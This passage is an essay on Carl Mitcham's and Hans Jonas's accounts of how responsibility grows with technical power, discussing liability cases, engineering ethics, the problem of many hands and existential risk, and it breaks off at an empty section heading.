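# Carl Mitcham on responsibility for technology, and its application to AI

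## Mitcham, Hans Jonas and the growth of responsibility

Carl Mitcham (born 1941) is an American philosopher of technology and engineering. In *Thinking through Technology* (1994), a critical introduction to the field, Mitcham distinguishes an engineering tradition, which takes technology to be central to human life, from a humanities tradition, which asks about its moral and cultural limits. Mitcham also edited the four-volume *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics* (2005). Mitcham is professor emeritus at the Colorado School of Mines and a visiting professor at Renmin University of China.

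Mitcham argues that people become responsible for more as their technical power grows, and that engineers therefore have a duty to consider more than their technical task requires. Similar arguments now appear in debates about the people who build artificial intelligence, though few who make them cite Mitcham. Mitcham first set out the argument in full in a chapter of *Responsibility and technology* subtitled "The Expanding Relationship" (Mitcham, 1987), then reworked it for the encyclopedia as *Responsibility* (Mitcham, 2005) and again in an online essay for BBVA OpenMind. All three combine a history of the idea of responsibility with a moral claim that draws heavily on the philosopher Hans Jonas.

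### A young word

The noun "responsibility" is newer than the adjective "responsible", and in 2005 Mitcham wrote that it was no more than 300 years old. The 1987 chapter opens with the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1776 described the responsibility of governors as a subject's right to a public explanation of every act of power over him. The chapter then turns to James Madison, who wrote in *The Federalist* (1788), a series of essays defending the proposed US constitution, that responsibility "must be limited to objects within the power of the responsible party".

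The Oxford English Dictionary's entry for *responsibility, n*, as it stood in 2017, includes uses older than Bentham's, which Mitcham called the earliest known. The word means trustworthiness in an example from 1642 and being accountable in one from 1737. These examples do little to weaken the thesis, because it depends on the sense of accountability, which does seem to date from the eighteenth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls the word "surprisingly modern" and traces its first philosophical use to debates about representative government.

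To explain why responsibility became important when it did, Mitcham follows the American philosopher Richard McKeon, who took up the question in 1957. In the old social order, hierarchy and duty determined what people owed. The scientific world view undermined that order, and a new one built only on equality and self-interest led to the worst exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. On McKeon's account, responsibility was the response to this crisis. Individuals would still pursue their own interests but would also take account of the interests and actions of others.

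McKeon tied the idea of responsibility to democracy, and Mitcham adds technology. Mitcham argues that Thomas Hobbes and John Locke pictured the human being as a maker and owner, that this picture prepared the way for both democracy and industry, and that the two have reinforced each other ever since. This part of the history has the least support. Developments in the same centuries need not have caused one another, and the dictionary's eighteenth-century examples are about ministers, banks and the directors of the East India Company, not machines.

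The evidence is better for the twentieth century. In December 1945 the newly formed Federation of Atomic Scientists asked its members to clarify scientists' responsibilities for the problems nuclear energy had brought. Before the war, Mitcham says, scientists would have described their responsibilities as doing good science, not faking experiments and cooperating with colleagues. In this case, a new technical power plainly led people to think they were responsible for more.

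### Liability without fault

Mitcham's main legal evidence is strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm regardless of intent or negligence. On this account, criminal liability shrank once courts began to ask what the accused had intended. Civil liability grew, and Mitcham uses two cases to link that growth to industry.

In the first case, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. The site was above old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The weight of the water broke through the shafts, and the water ran along disused workings into a neighbour's mine. The neighbour, Thomas Fletcher, sued and lost, but won in the next court, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Lord Cranworth said that someone who accumulates on his land a thing that may do damage if it escapes is responsible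 "however careful he may have been".

Both the encyclopedia entry and the online essay swap the parties in this story, making Fletcher the owner of the reservoir and Rylands the owner of the flooded mine. The mistake may come from the heading of the Lords' judgment, which lists the mill owners as plaintiffs and Fletcher as defendant because the mill owners had brought the appeal.

The swap does not change the rule. Two other details matter more to Mitcham's use of the case. First, the Lords accepted that the engineer and the contractor had failed to take reasonable care, while the owners had known of no weakness in the works. The accident could therefore have been prevented, and owners who were not at fault paid for the carelessness of the professionals they had hired. Second, the judges did not think they were inventing a rule for the industrial age, although industry created many more occasions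 to apply the old principle. Mr Justice Blackburn, whose statement of the law the Lords adopted, illustrated it with straying cattle and a leaking privy as well as fumes from an alkali works.

The second case comes closer to supporting Mitcham's argument. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later, he was turning a large piece of wood on it when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. Expert witnesses blamed inadequate set screws. The manufacturer objected that Greenman had given notice of a breach of warranty too late. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), Justice Roger Traynor (whom Mitcham calls chief justice, a post he did not yet hold) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of California that the claim did not depend on a warranty. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it markets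 an article knowing that buyers will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The purpose, Traynor wrote, was to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries rather than the injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

Strict liability does look like responsibility following power and knowledge, but it is a responsibility to pay. *Responsibility*, a keyword essay from the University of Pittsburgh, separates retrospective responsibility, which is close to liability, from prospective responsibility, which consists of duties still to be carried out. Strict liability is retrospective. Mitcham wants engineers to ask what else might go wrong, but a manufacturer that never asks can still meet strict liability in full by compensating every victim.

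Prospective duties have usually come with a position. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term role responsibility for what a person must answer for because of a position, such as engineer, doctor or parent. He distinguished it from responsibility as cause, as liability and as mental capacity. Mitcham doubts that roles are still enough, and cites the philosopher John Ladd on medicine. Ladd argued that doctors lose some of their professional autonomy as they come to depend on technical services, and concluded that an ethics of roles must give way to an ethics of power. By contrast, Caroline Whitbeck, whom Mitcham also cites, holds that most moral responsibilities belong to some people and not to others, because few relationships and little knowledge are common to everyone. An ethics of power therefore has to explain how having power creates a duty that no role assigns, and Mitcham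 turns to Jonas for that explanation.

### Jonas's argument

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born philosopher who taught for many years in New York. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) gave an early version of the argument, which he expanded in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The argument has four steps.

1. Earlier ethics dealt with near and short-lived effects. "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means both suppose that the person acting and the person affected share a present. Nature seemed beyond lasting harm, so nobody owed it anything, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects that he had not intended.
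2. Modern technology reaches the whole biosphere and future generations. Its effects are often irreversible, and they accumulate, so that each act changes the conditions under which the next person acts. Past experience then becomes a poor guide.
3. Responsibility is a function of power and knowledge. It was small while they were small, and it has grown with them. Knowing the consequences becomes a duty in its own right. Since the power to act runs ahead of the power to predict, admitting ignorance is part of that duty.
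4. People therefore have a new duty to the future, which no earlier ethics contained: to see that there will go on being a world fit for human beings, and human beings in it.

Jonas states the duty as an imperative modelled on Kant's, that people must act so that the effects of what they do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He offers three other wordings, the plainest of which forbids compromising the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely on earth. Kant's test was whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. Jonas points out that this test cannot justify his own imperative, because a person can will the good of the present at the expense of the future, or even the end of humanity, without contradiction. He also says that the imperative applies to public policy rather than private conduct, since only collective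 action has effects on this scale.

In 1972 Jonas recommended restraint, as second best to wisdom, when people cannot foresee the effects of technology. In the later book he went further and advised giving more weight to fearful forecasts than to hopeful ones, a method he called the heuristics of fear. Diniz, in *As limitações das éticas tradicionais e a fundamentação da ética da responsabilidade*, treats this method, together with a comparative study of possible futures, as a main part of Jonas's answer to the limits of traditional ethics. The method marks a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, since Jonas had said in the lecture that fear works only for dangers close enough to affect us. In the book, people have to work at being afraid on behalf of others, by picturing harms that they will not live to see. The advice is easiest to follow when the only frightening forecast is about going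 ahead with a technology. If giving up the technology might also end in disaster, as giving up a vaccine might, the advice offers no way to choose between the two fears.

### From power to duty

The argument rests mostly on the claim that responsibility is a function of power and knowledge, and Madison's sentence helps show what is unclear in that claim. Madison treats power as a limit on responsibility, so that nobody should answer for what they could not affect. Jonas also treats it as a source of responsibility, which means that those who can affect a thing must answer for it. The first idea does not imply the second. For example, a passer-by who could open a stranger's garden gate has no duty to look after the garden.

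Mukerji's *Technological progress and responsibility* gives the most careful test of the step. Mukerji distinguishes being the author of an action, and so owing reasons for it, from being required to do something in particular. People owe reasons for each choice they face in daily life. A new technology may add a choice or add an option to an existing one, and either increases what they have to give reasons for. The rocket gave NASA a decision about the moon that nobody had faced before. A faster train gives a traveller from Munich to Hamburg another option, which they must justify taking or refusing. Since new technology adds options and, Mukerji claims, never removes any, it can increase people's responsibility in the first sense but not reduce it.

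The word "never" is too strong, because Jonas's main worry is that what one generation does with its technology may leave the next with fewer options. Still, it seems right that the person who holds the new power has more to give reasons for.

Mukerji insists that a new option does not necessarily mean that A must also *do* more. The option may be so risky that A should leave it alone. But it may also create a duty when combined with a reason that already existed. Mukerji's example is from Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that relief workers could by then direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on the same block. This new means of helping, together with the old reason to relieve suffering, created a duty. The physicist Edward Teller shows how much depends on the reasons. He agreed in 1947 that atomic scientists had new responsibilities, and counted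 among them the rapid development of atomic energy.

The argument therefore needs a premise about what people owe one another. For most purposes an ordinary one is enough, such as that people should not expose others to serious harm without a good enough reason. If people can harm strangers who are far away or not yet born, it follows that they have a duty to consider them, and no new ethics is needed. Jonas wanted more than this, because the premise supports a duty to protect whoever will live in the future but does not obviously support a duty to ensure that anyone will.

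### An "ought" from facts about life

Jonas based that further duty on the nature of living things. He argued that all organisms pursue ends, if only staying alive, and that to pursue an end is to value something, so there is value in nature before any human being puts it there. Human beings can also take responsibility for what they value, and Jonas concluded that a world with such beings in it ought to continue. His model case is the newborn child. *The Unspeakable and Beyond*, by the pseudonymous blogger vulpesvale, summarises his view as being that the child's bare existence is a demand on whoever is present. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, sees this as a reversal of older theories, in which the weak had to justify themselves to God, the sovereign or the law, because Jonas requires the powerful to justify themselves to the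 vulnerable. The reversal is not entirely new, since Bentham's governors already owed their subjects an explanation, but Jonas adds the case of the unborn, who cannot ask for one.

The standard objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be. The fact that organisms strive to live does not imply that anyone should help them do so. If it did, we should also help viruses and parasites, which reproduce themselves too.

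Jonas's defenders reply that he saw the difficulty and did not simply derive morals from biology. According to Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas thinks that only metaphysics can justify the move from "is" to "ought". Sganzerla (2013) argues that Jonas draws on biology without holding a naturalistic morality. The best form of the reply is that if organisms really do value things, then some facts about life are already facts about value. Hume's gap arises if nature contains no values, and Jonas thinks that modern science reached that picture by leaving purposes out, not by finding that there were none.

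This clears Jonas of an obvious mistake in logic, but it does not establish the duty. One can accept that a creature's life is good *for it* and still ask why anyone else must preserve it, let alone why humanity must go on for ever. Only those who accept Jonas's metaphysics have an answer. He admitted this difficulty in the 1972 lecture, where he called for a theory to support the new ethics and then wrote, "here is where I get stuck".

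### What Mitcham keeps

Mitcham adopts Jonas's historical contrast between old and new technology, his view that responsibility depends on power and knowledge, and his conclusion that care for the future of humanity has become a duty. The online essay quotes Jonas on all of these. But when Mitcham explains Jonas there and in the encyclopedia, he leaves out Jonas's imperative and his advice about fear. He briefly mentions Jonas's metaphysics of life as part of a European tradition but does not build on it.

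Because Mitcham leaves these out, an engineer can accept that new powers call for wider attention without holding any view about purposes in nature. But his argument then lacks the kind of foundation Jonas tried to provide. Courts, churches and scientists have come to speak of wider responsibilities, but this is only a fact about what people have done, so Hume's question applies to it as well. The ordinary rule against endangering others would supply much of the missing foundation, though Mitcham does not set the argument out that way.

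Mitcham also changes who has the duty. Jonas addressed governments and whole societies because he thought no individual acts on the scale that worried him. Mitcham assigns the duty to inventors and engineers at work, and calls it "duty plus *respicere*", a duty to take more into account.

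## The duty to take more into account

### What engineers used to owe

The ideal of medicine is health and that of law is justice, but engineering's ideal is harder to name. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, Mitcham describes the history of engineers' professional duties as a search for one. The first engineers were soldiers who built and operated catapults and battering rams, and their duty was to obey. In the eighteenth century, civil engineers began to build roads, water supplies and sewers for civilian use, but they remained loyal to whichever institution they served.

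A duty of obedience specifies whom an engineer should serve, but not whether the work is worth doing. Mitcham (1998), in *The Importance of Philosophy to Engineering*, finds the same gap in a modern definition of engineering design. The traditional definition of engineering included the purpose of benefiting humankind. In its definition of design, the board that accredits US engineering degrees had replaced this purpose with meeting "desired needs" or a "stated objective". Mitcham says an engineer who accepted only that standard would be a hired gun, who could serve the profession equally well by designing concentration camps or non-polluting chemical plants. The board did not want such engineers either, so it also required half a year of humanities and social sciences.

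By the late nineteenth century engineers were more numerous and powerful, and many clashed with their superiors. The word "responsibility" came into engineering ethics around this time, with a grand meaning. Henry Prout, a former military engineer who managed a signal company, told civil engineers at Cornell in 1906 that their profession would guide humanity forward and bore "a responsibility such as men have never before been called upon to face". The technocracy movement wanted engineers to hold political power, with efficiency as their equivalent of health or justice. Mitcham objects that this ideal tends to undermine democracy, and that communist and fascist governments often appealed to it. He adds that efficiency is only a ratio of outputs to inputs, so it depends on what people decide to count. For example, a factory that empties its waste into a river can be called efficient if the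 calculation leaves out the damage to the river.

From the late 1940s, American codes of engineering ethics increasingly put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. Mitcham objects that engineers often had little expert knowledge of these things, a problem he elsewhere calls the philosophical inadequacy of engineering. A duty to take more into account suits such engineers because it requires them to look for what they have missed, but does not require them to know already what welfare is.

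### The argument from models

Mitcham traces the phrase "duty plus *respicere*" to a 1994 chapter, reprinted as *Engineering design research and social responsibility* (Mitcham, 1997). *Respicere* is Latin for "to look back at" or "to have regard for", and in *Responsibility* Mitcham explains the phrase as including more in one's circumspection. The engineer should do the job properly and also look around for what the job leaves out. Mitcham's reasons are spread over several works, and together they suggest this argument:

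1. People who make things for others should respond to whatever could make those things harmful.
2. Artisans meet most such factors directly. They can see a fire and feel whether a stone sits firmly, and they learn about poisons from the injuries of those who came before them.
3. Engineers work through instruments, calculated pressures and flows, and simplified models, which leave out a good deal to keep the problem manageable.
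4. Whatever a model leaves out still exists where people use the product.
5. Engineers must therefore look beyond the model on purpose, and look further as their power grows.

The contrast between artisans and engineers comes from the OpenMind essay. The point about leaving things out comes from *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, where Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham write that engineers routinely exclude broader considerations to make their thinking manageable. They credit this to a 1994 work by Mitcham, most likely the same chapter. Mitcham does not make the point about models in the 1998 essay. The first and fourth steps are a reconstruction of what the conclusion needs.

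In the OpenMind essay, Mitcham stresses how much engineers take into account, such as the chemical composition of materials, which no artisan could experience. This is compatible with their leaving other things out, since an engineer may know far more about the steel than a blacksmith did but far less about the people who will stand on it. Mitcham then argues that because making things has become more conscious and rational, moral conduct must too. This is only an analogy, and what engineers leave out is a better reason for the duty to take more into account.

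Mitcham's contrast with artisans is also too sharp. Potters glazed cups with lead for centuries, and they couldn't detect the danger by sight or touch. This weakens his history more than his conclusion, since it suggests that makers needed to take more into account long before there were engineers.

Mitcham's best illustration is in the 1998 essay, which describes a related duty he calls "the imperative to remain connected". In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The design called for long rods running from the roof trusses through the fourth-floor walkway to hold up the second-floor one. Rods of that length were not available, so the contractor used two shorter rods in place of each long one. This in effect hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which then had to carry the weight of both. Mitcham faults the contractor for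 not understanding how the load travelled, and the designers for not seeing that their specification would be hard to build.

The case supports looking beyond the calculations to ask how a contractor will build the design, which any competent engineer would agree designers should do. It is much weaker evidence that engineers must also consider how their work affects society.

### Edison's vote recorder

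Mitcham supports the wider claim with the example of Thomas Edison, who invented an electric machine to count a legislature's votes but found that the legislature preferred its old method. Edison resolved never again to invent what he thought the world needed without first asking what people wanted. Mitcham concludes that good artisans could follow the traditions of their craft, but inventors also have to respond to the economy, consumer demand and more, and that learning to do so makes them responsible.

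Edison's story is an odd example of a duty, because he wasted his own effort, the machine injured nobody, and his resolution was good business. Mitcham partly concedes this when he remarks that marketing did not yet exist.

A company can also study its users closely in order to exploit them. Van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues (2023), in *How Engineers Can Care from a Distance*, say that engineers at Facebook, Instagram and Apple deliberately built addictive features into their products. Those engineers took a great deal about their users into account. If the duty is to rule out what they did, it has to include regard for people as well as attention to them. Mitcham explains the Latin verb with the word "circumspection", which covers only attention, although the verb itself covers both.

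### Birth, eating and dying

Mitcham extends the duty beyond engineers. In 1998 he wrote that everyone is an engineer to some extent, since even packing a box is a small design problem. In the OpenMind essay, he asks whether all citizens of a technological society have taken on responsibility for public safety, health and welfare, since they share in the power of technology by supporting scientific education and research and depending on the products.

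Mitcham gives three examples of how ordinary life has changed. Wanting children is a virtue where many die young, but where most survive it leads to overpopulation, and people must limit the desire by thinking about long-term consequences. Eating once needed little thought, because the available food and a day's physical work kept it healthy. People with plentiful industrial food and no physical labour need nutritional science and labels. Death used to be easy to recognise because the heart or breathing stopped. Once machines could keep both going, people needed a definition of death based on instruments that measure brain function.

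Some of the examples support the duty better than others. In many countries where nearly all children survive, birth rates have fallen below the level that keeps a population stable, and few of the parents can have been thinking about the future of the species. Eating badly mostly harms the eater. Death is the most convincing example, because a ventilator does remove the old sign, but doctors and lawmakers worked out the new definition, and most people have never had to think about it. Mitcham is right that habits can stop working when technology changes the conditions they were suited to, but it does not follow that everyone has to rethink them.

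### Ethical sensitivity

Nobody can take a thing into account without noticing it. The ability to notice that a situation raises an ethical question is called ethical sensitivity, and Mitcham studied it with Kathryn Weaver and Janice Morse in a 2008 article that drew on nursing. He and Weaver returned to it in 2016 and extended it to engineering. As van Grunsven and colleagues summarise their account, ethical sensitivity has three parts:

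- **Moral perception** is picking up a cue, often felt as a "gut-level jolt", that something in routine work needs attention.
- **Affectivity** is putting oneself in the client's place.
- **Dividing loyalties** means standing back from the immediate situation, and from privileged relationships, to weigh other people's views, expert opinion and codes of conduct.

On this account, all three are necessary. A jolt can mislead, sympathy can be biased, and codes may favour the powerful or be older than the problem. Professionals have to move back and forth between the three so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

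Van Grunsven and colleagues cite a review of American engineering ethics courses in which 25 of 26 articles listed ethical sensitivity or awareness as a goal, but they doubt that an account based on nursing fits engineers. They quote a description of a newly qualified nurse in Norway who whispers to a young woman with severe pregnancy sickness, watches her face while checking the drip, and helps her take one mouthful of water. They compare this with Louis Bucciarelli's observations of an engineering firm, where people sketched, ran computer analyses, phoned subcontractors and argued. The product's users do not appear in his observations. A patient can give a nurse the jolt, but engineers seldom meet the people their work affects. Weaver and Mitcham accept that engineers must be sensitive to all of those people, but their comparison with nursing relies on the client.

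Van Grunsven and colleagues suggest two kinds of care that work at a distance. In generalized care, engineers treat a few people as representatives of a larger group and attend to their needs. In universalized care, engineers respond to the fact that everyone depends on technology and is vulnerable when it fails, for example by keeping a bridge or a pacemaker reliable.

The same researchers describe a workshop in which students, in groups of four, read users' accounts of a healthcare device and then rebuilt it from scrap material. One student, who worked on a tricycle for people with limited mobility, recalled the group asking how a grandmother would react. The exercise got students to think about users, but the researchers point out that the students slipped back into caring about one particular person. Interviews with participants cannot show whether they will notice more once they are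 at work.

Distance may also matter less than the comparison with nursing suggests. At the Hyatt Regency, the warning sign was a pair of rods where the design had one, and it would have alarmed only someone who understood the loads. For engineers, ethical sensitivity may partly be technical skill, used with the structure's purpose in mind.

### When to stop looking

A duty to take more into account has no obvious end. In *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, Whitbeck shows how many more things engineers now have to consider for safety alone. They have to ask whether a boiler will explode in normal use and whether a boat will be safe in the accidents boats are likely to have. They also have to allow for children who may play house inside a clothes dryer, and for mechanics who may take tempting shortcuts, like those that led to the crash of a DC-10 airliner in 1979. If every disaster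 adds a question, engineers can never finish asking, and after any accident a critic can name one more thing they should have considered.

Mitcham sets no limit on this duty in the OpenMind essay, but he says that the need to respond grows with technological power, so the designer of a garden chair can stop sooner than the designer of a dam. Whitbeck adds two limits. Meeting one responsibility should not take so much time that a person neglects other major ones. Trying to prevent every harmful misuse can also be self-defeating, because it may block uses that would have made people healthier or safer.

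Together these suggest a workable rule, which is to keep looking as long as there is a fair chance of finding a harm serious enough to justify the time. The rule takes judgement to apply, as most duties of care do. A professional society could use it to discipline an engineer who hardly looked at all, but not to settle closer cases.

### What nobody could foresee

Even a careful search can miss some harms. Whitbeck describes a heart patient who was connected to two devices that were plugged into opposite walls of a hospital room. A janitor in the next room plugged in a vacuum cleaner with a near short circuit, and the current in the ground wire killed the patient. The death showed that medical devices needed a standard for electrical isolation, so later designers knew what to check.

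Experience helps less with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several failures in a complex system combine in a way that neither its designers nor its operators could have anticipated. Adding safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can fail, and some encourage risk. Whitbeck notes that safety devices on ships let captains go faster, and the accident rate did not fall.

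It would be unfair to require engineers to foresee such things. But an engineer can fulfil a duty to look and still be surprised, and need not do all the looking at the start. Fisher and colleagues argue that funding decisions often come too early for anyone to predict a technology's effects, while regulation often comes too late to change them. They want scientists and engineers to think about society during research and design, when many choices are still open, and call this midstream modulation. They concede that greater awareness may not lead to clear changes in what engineers do, but they regard awareness as a precondition for change.

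Reassessing later helps only if there is still time to correct the mistake. Whitbeck asks when an accident's effects might be so great that "we cannot afford to 'learn from experience'". Somebody then has to decide whether a technology is too dangerous to pursue, and she thinks engineering design alone cannot settle the question.

### A duty on everyone

The American engineer Frank Collins argued in 1973 that engineers have only special responsibilities and, in Mitcham's reading, no general ones. Collins thought engineers should exercise their responsibility for the effects of technology through their daily work and technical societies, and by bringing their expertise to public debate. He also thought it natural that the public blamed them, since they had spent years claiming full credit for technology's achievements.

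Whitbeck also holds that most responsibilities are special. She explains why knowledge matters so much by saying that even if she could guide a surgeon's hand, she would not know what to do. This is awkward for Mitcham, because if all citizens are responsible for public safety, it is unclear who in particular has to check the rods.

Mitcham asks in reply whether responsibilities limited by role can be adequate when everyone exercises some technical power. But he also accepts Jonas's principle that responsibility depends on power and knowledge, and a hotel guest has very little of either. So the duty on everyone can only be light. Citizens should ask what they are supporting when they vote and buy, and engineers should find out the answers. Collins's view depends on citizens doing at least this much, because engineers cannot contribute to a public debate if nobody else takes part.

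A special responsibility can still be wider than a job description. Whitbeck borrows from John Ladd the idea of official responsibility, which belongs to a post and passes completely to whoever holds it next. A professional's moral responsibility does not pass on like this. Even if an employer wrote a job description that required unethical conduct, the engineer in that job would still have a responsibility to draw attention to safety problems.

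## Limits on what engineers can know, plan and answer for alone

### What welfare is

An engineer who looks for what a job leaves out still has to judge which omissions matter. Under the codes, the omissions that matter are those that affect the public's safety, health and welfare. Mitcham's 2009 article in *The Monist*, *A Philosophical Inadequacy of Engineering*, is about engineers' lack of special knowledge of safety, health and welfare.

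Mitcham gave an earlier version as a lecture, which a Royal Academy of Engineering workshop programme (2008) lists as "The Philosophical Weakness of Engineering as a Profession". He grouped engineering with business and the military as occupations that, unlike medicine and law, lack an ideal that is good in itself. In *The True Grand Challenge for Engineering* (2014), he says that medical students deal with the meaning of health in virtually every course. Engineering has a field called safety engineering, but none called health engineering or welfare engineering.

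Engineering would need to find an ideal if it had none, but it needs only better courses if it has promised three goods and teaches one. The complaint about courses is easier to defend, because the engineering codes do name the goods. But Mitcham is too generous to medicine, since medical students mostly study particular diseases and treatments, and philosophers still disagree about what health is. An engineer also doesn't need a theory of welfare to know that a walkway should not collapse onto people. The gap in teaching matters more when goods conflict, as when a new road would shorten thousands of journeys but divide a neighbourhood.

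The engineer David Goldberg answered the lecture within months in *Is Engineering Philosophically Weak?* (2009). He agrees that engineering is weak, but in the sense that engineers reflect less on the nature of their work than some other professionals do. He attributes the contrast with medicine and law to their institutions. Doctors can usually presume that helping a patient also serves society, while engineers work within more complicated arrangements and cannot. An unsigned summary of his later chapter, *Chapter 30 Is Engineering Philosophically Weak?* (2024), includes a comparison with soldiers, whose army would stop working as an army if each of them acted on a private idea of what would bring peace. This is a good reason not to expect a single ideal to guide every engineer, but engineers in a large organisation still need to know enough about welfare to recognise when they should object.

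Michael Davis, an American philosopher who writes on engineering as a profession, does not seem to have replied to Mitcham directly. In *Engineering and ethics*, Davis (2021) says that many questions in the field are about how to interpret "public", "safety" and "paramount". So people who work on engineering ethics do examine its terms, although his list omits health and welfare, the two that Mitcham thinks engineering schools neglect. Davis comes closer to agreeing with Mitcham in *Temporal Limits on What Engineers Can Plan* (2019), where he writes that engineers still lack professional standards for distributing benefits and burdens, for example between the people who use the most energy and those who suffer most from the pollution.

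Mitcham's remedy is self-knowledge. In 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering published fourteen "grand challenges", including affordable solar power and energy from fusion. Mitcham adds another, for engineers to think critically about what they are doing to the world. He argues that their designs shape people's lives as much as laws do, and that nobody would want legislators to pass laws without examining them. Yet engineering students commonly take little more than a semester's worth of humanities and social science in an eight-semester degree, and their teachers tend to value these courses only as training in communication. Mitcham wants broader curricula and even BA degrees in engineering.

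A philosophy course would teach students that people disagree about what welfare is, without settling the question. Knowing about the disagreement still gives an engineer a reason to ask the people affected. But Mitcham (2021), in *Engineering Existential Risks*, warns that the public is also unclear about these values and that public relations can shape how people see them.

### Many hands

Engineers also rarely decide anything alone. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it, which is known as the problem of many hands. According to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, Dennis Thompson was one of the first to state the problem. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results.

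*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and others, uses a stricter definition, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The problem of many hands arises when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual responsible. Suppose ten teams designing an aircraft each add a little weight, all within the rules they were given. The aircraft ends up too heavy to fly safely, and nobody had the job of adding up the total. No individual is to blame, so better records would not identify a culprit. An engineer with a duty plus *respicere* might discover the excess weight by asking the other teams, but this would help only if someone with authority then acted on it.

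In 2000 Mitcham and René von Schomberg proposed moving from role responsibility to co-responsibility, which professionals, institutions and the public share. Mitcham applied the idea to honesty in research in 2003. He wanted co-responsibility to connect the scientists' role with the rest of society, not to abolish roles. He thought scientists had rediscovered the value of role responsibility while modern philosophers were appealing to abstract principles.

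Fisher and colleagues give two examples of why professionals need that connection. The biologist Rachel Carson warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), and her ideas made progress mainly because the government set up the Environmental Protection Agency. A committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science argued for protecting whistleblowers, but they had to rely on federal and state rules for actual protection.

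Mitcham (2020), in *The Ethics of Technology*, gives an even better example of co-responsibility, though he does not use that word for it. For thousands of years people could usually judge drinking water by its look, smell and taste. City water may contain chemicals that nobody can detect this way, so governments had to create agencies to supply and monitor it. Citizens need to understand enough to keep some watch on the agencies and to see why they should pay taxes for them.

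Sharing responsibility with the whole public could easily make the problem of many hands worse, because it involves more people. The water system shows how to avoid this. Everyone has a part, but testing the water is a particular agency's job, and citizens know whom to blame if nobody does it.

### Changing research from within

Midstream modulation, the attempt to bring social questions into research while it is under way, gives scientists and engineers their own role. Fisher and colleagues divide the development of a technology into three overlapping stages. Policymakers decide upstream what research to authorise, researchers decide midstream how to carry it out, and users decide downstream whether to adopt the results. Researchers already respond to social influences without noticing. Once they notice, they can respond deliberately, and may eventually steer their work towards explicit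 goals.

The idea grew out of a 2003 US law that called for nanotechnology development to include research on social and ethical concerns, so that this research could influence the technology's direction. In *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, Erik Fisher notes that there was no clear precedent for doing this, and names Mahajan and Mitcham as his advisers.

Fisher then worked with researchers in an engineering laboratory. A summary on the web page *Nanotechnology and Society* reports that social influences did affect the researchers' decisions, and that the researchers became aware they could adjust those decisions. The exchanges added something of value to the research without hampering it. Fisher was trying only to make the researchers aware of their choices, but one researcher changed several decisions as a result.

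The study lasted 33 months, and CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, called the evidence preliminary. Fisher therefore led a larger project to test whether the results held in a wide range of laboratories around the world. *Socio-technical Integration Research* describes this project, in which humanists and social scientists joined laboratories and worked alongside the researchers there. CSPO later reported that a typical outcome was that researchers learned to recognise their own part in larger social and technical systems.

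These findings should reassure engineers who fear that ethical questions will slow them down. They are weaker evidence that the public benefits, because researchers can become more thoughtful without making anything safer. Also, a research group that can change how it carries out a project has usually had no say in whether the project should exist. Fisher and colleagues mention one exception, the temporary ban on recombinant DNA research in the mid-1970s, which came largely from within science.

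### What Ord leaves out

In *Engineering Existential Risks*, Mitcham considers whether some projects should exist at all. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe a paradox behind this worry. By using technology to control more of their environment, people seem to have created risks, such as climate change, that they can hardly control.

Mitcham says that experts have mostly treated risk as limited to a particular project, place or group of people. The threat of nuclear war went beyond those limits, as did damage to the ozone layer later. Chemical engineers invented Freon, which harmed the ozone layer, and also found a replacement. But replacing it also took political work, which led to an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987.

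An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Mitcham traces the idea from the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), through the cosmologist Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord counts three ways to lose that potential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which nobody can escape. The dangers he discusses include nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence.

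Mitcham objects that engineers helped to create all of these, yet "engineering" is not in Ord's index. Ord writes about technology but does not examine the activity of making it. Mitcham thinks this hides the fact that engineers often present their work as a solution to risks although it also creates new ones, and that some go on building what they themselves consider dangerous. The journalist Nicole Perlroth found this among developers of cyberweapons.

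Ord believes that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. He does not want to stop technological progress, but he would slow it somewhat and spend at least as much on addressing its dangers as people spend on ice cream. Mitcham replaces Ord's "we" with "engineers" and argues that engineers' unprecedented power requires unprecedented responsibility. He adds that it may also require unprecedented restraint. This is very close to Jonas's argument, but Mitcham draws on Ord here and does not cite Jonas.

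It would be unfair to blame engineers for all of Ord's risks. Governments ordered the nuclear weapons, and almost everyone who burns fuel contributes to climate change. But Mitcham's shift of focus to engineers has a practical advantage, because a profession can adopt rules about what its members will and will not build.

### Two or three generations

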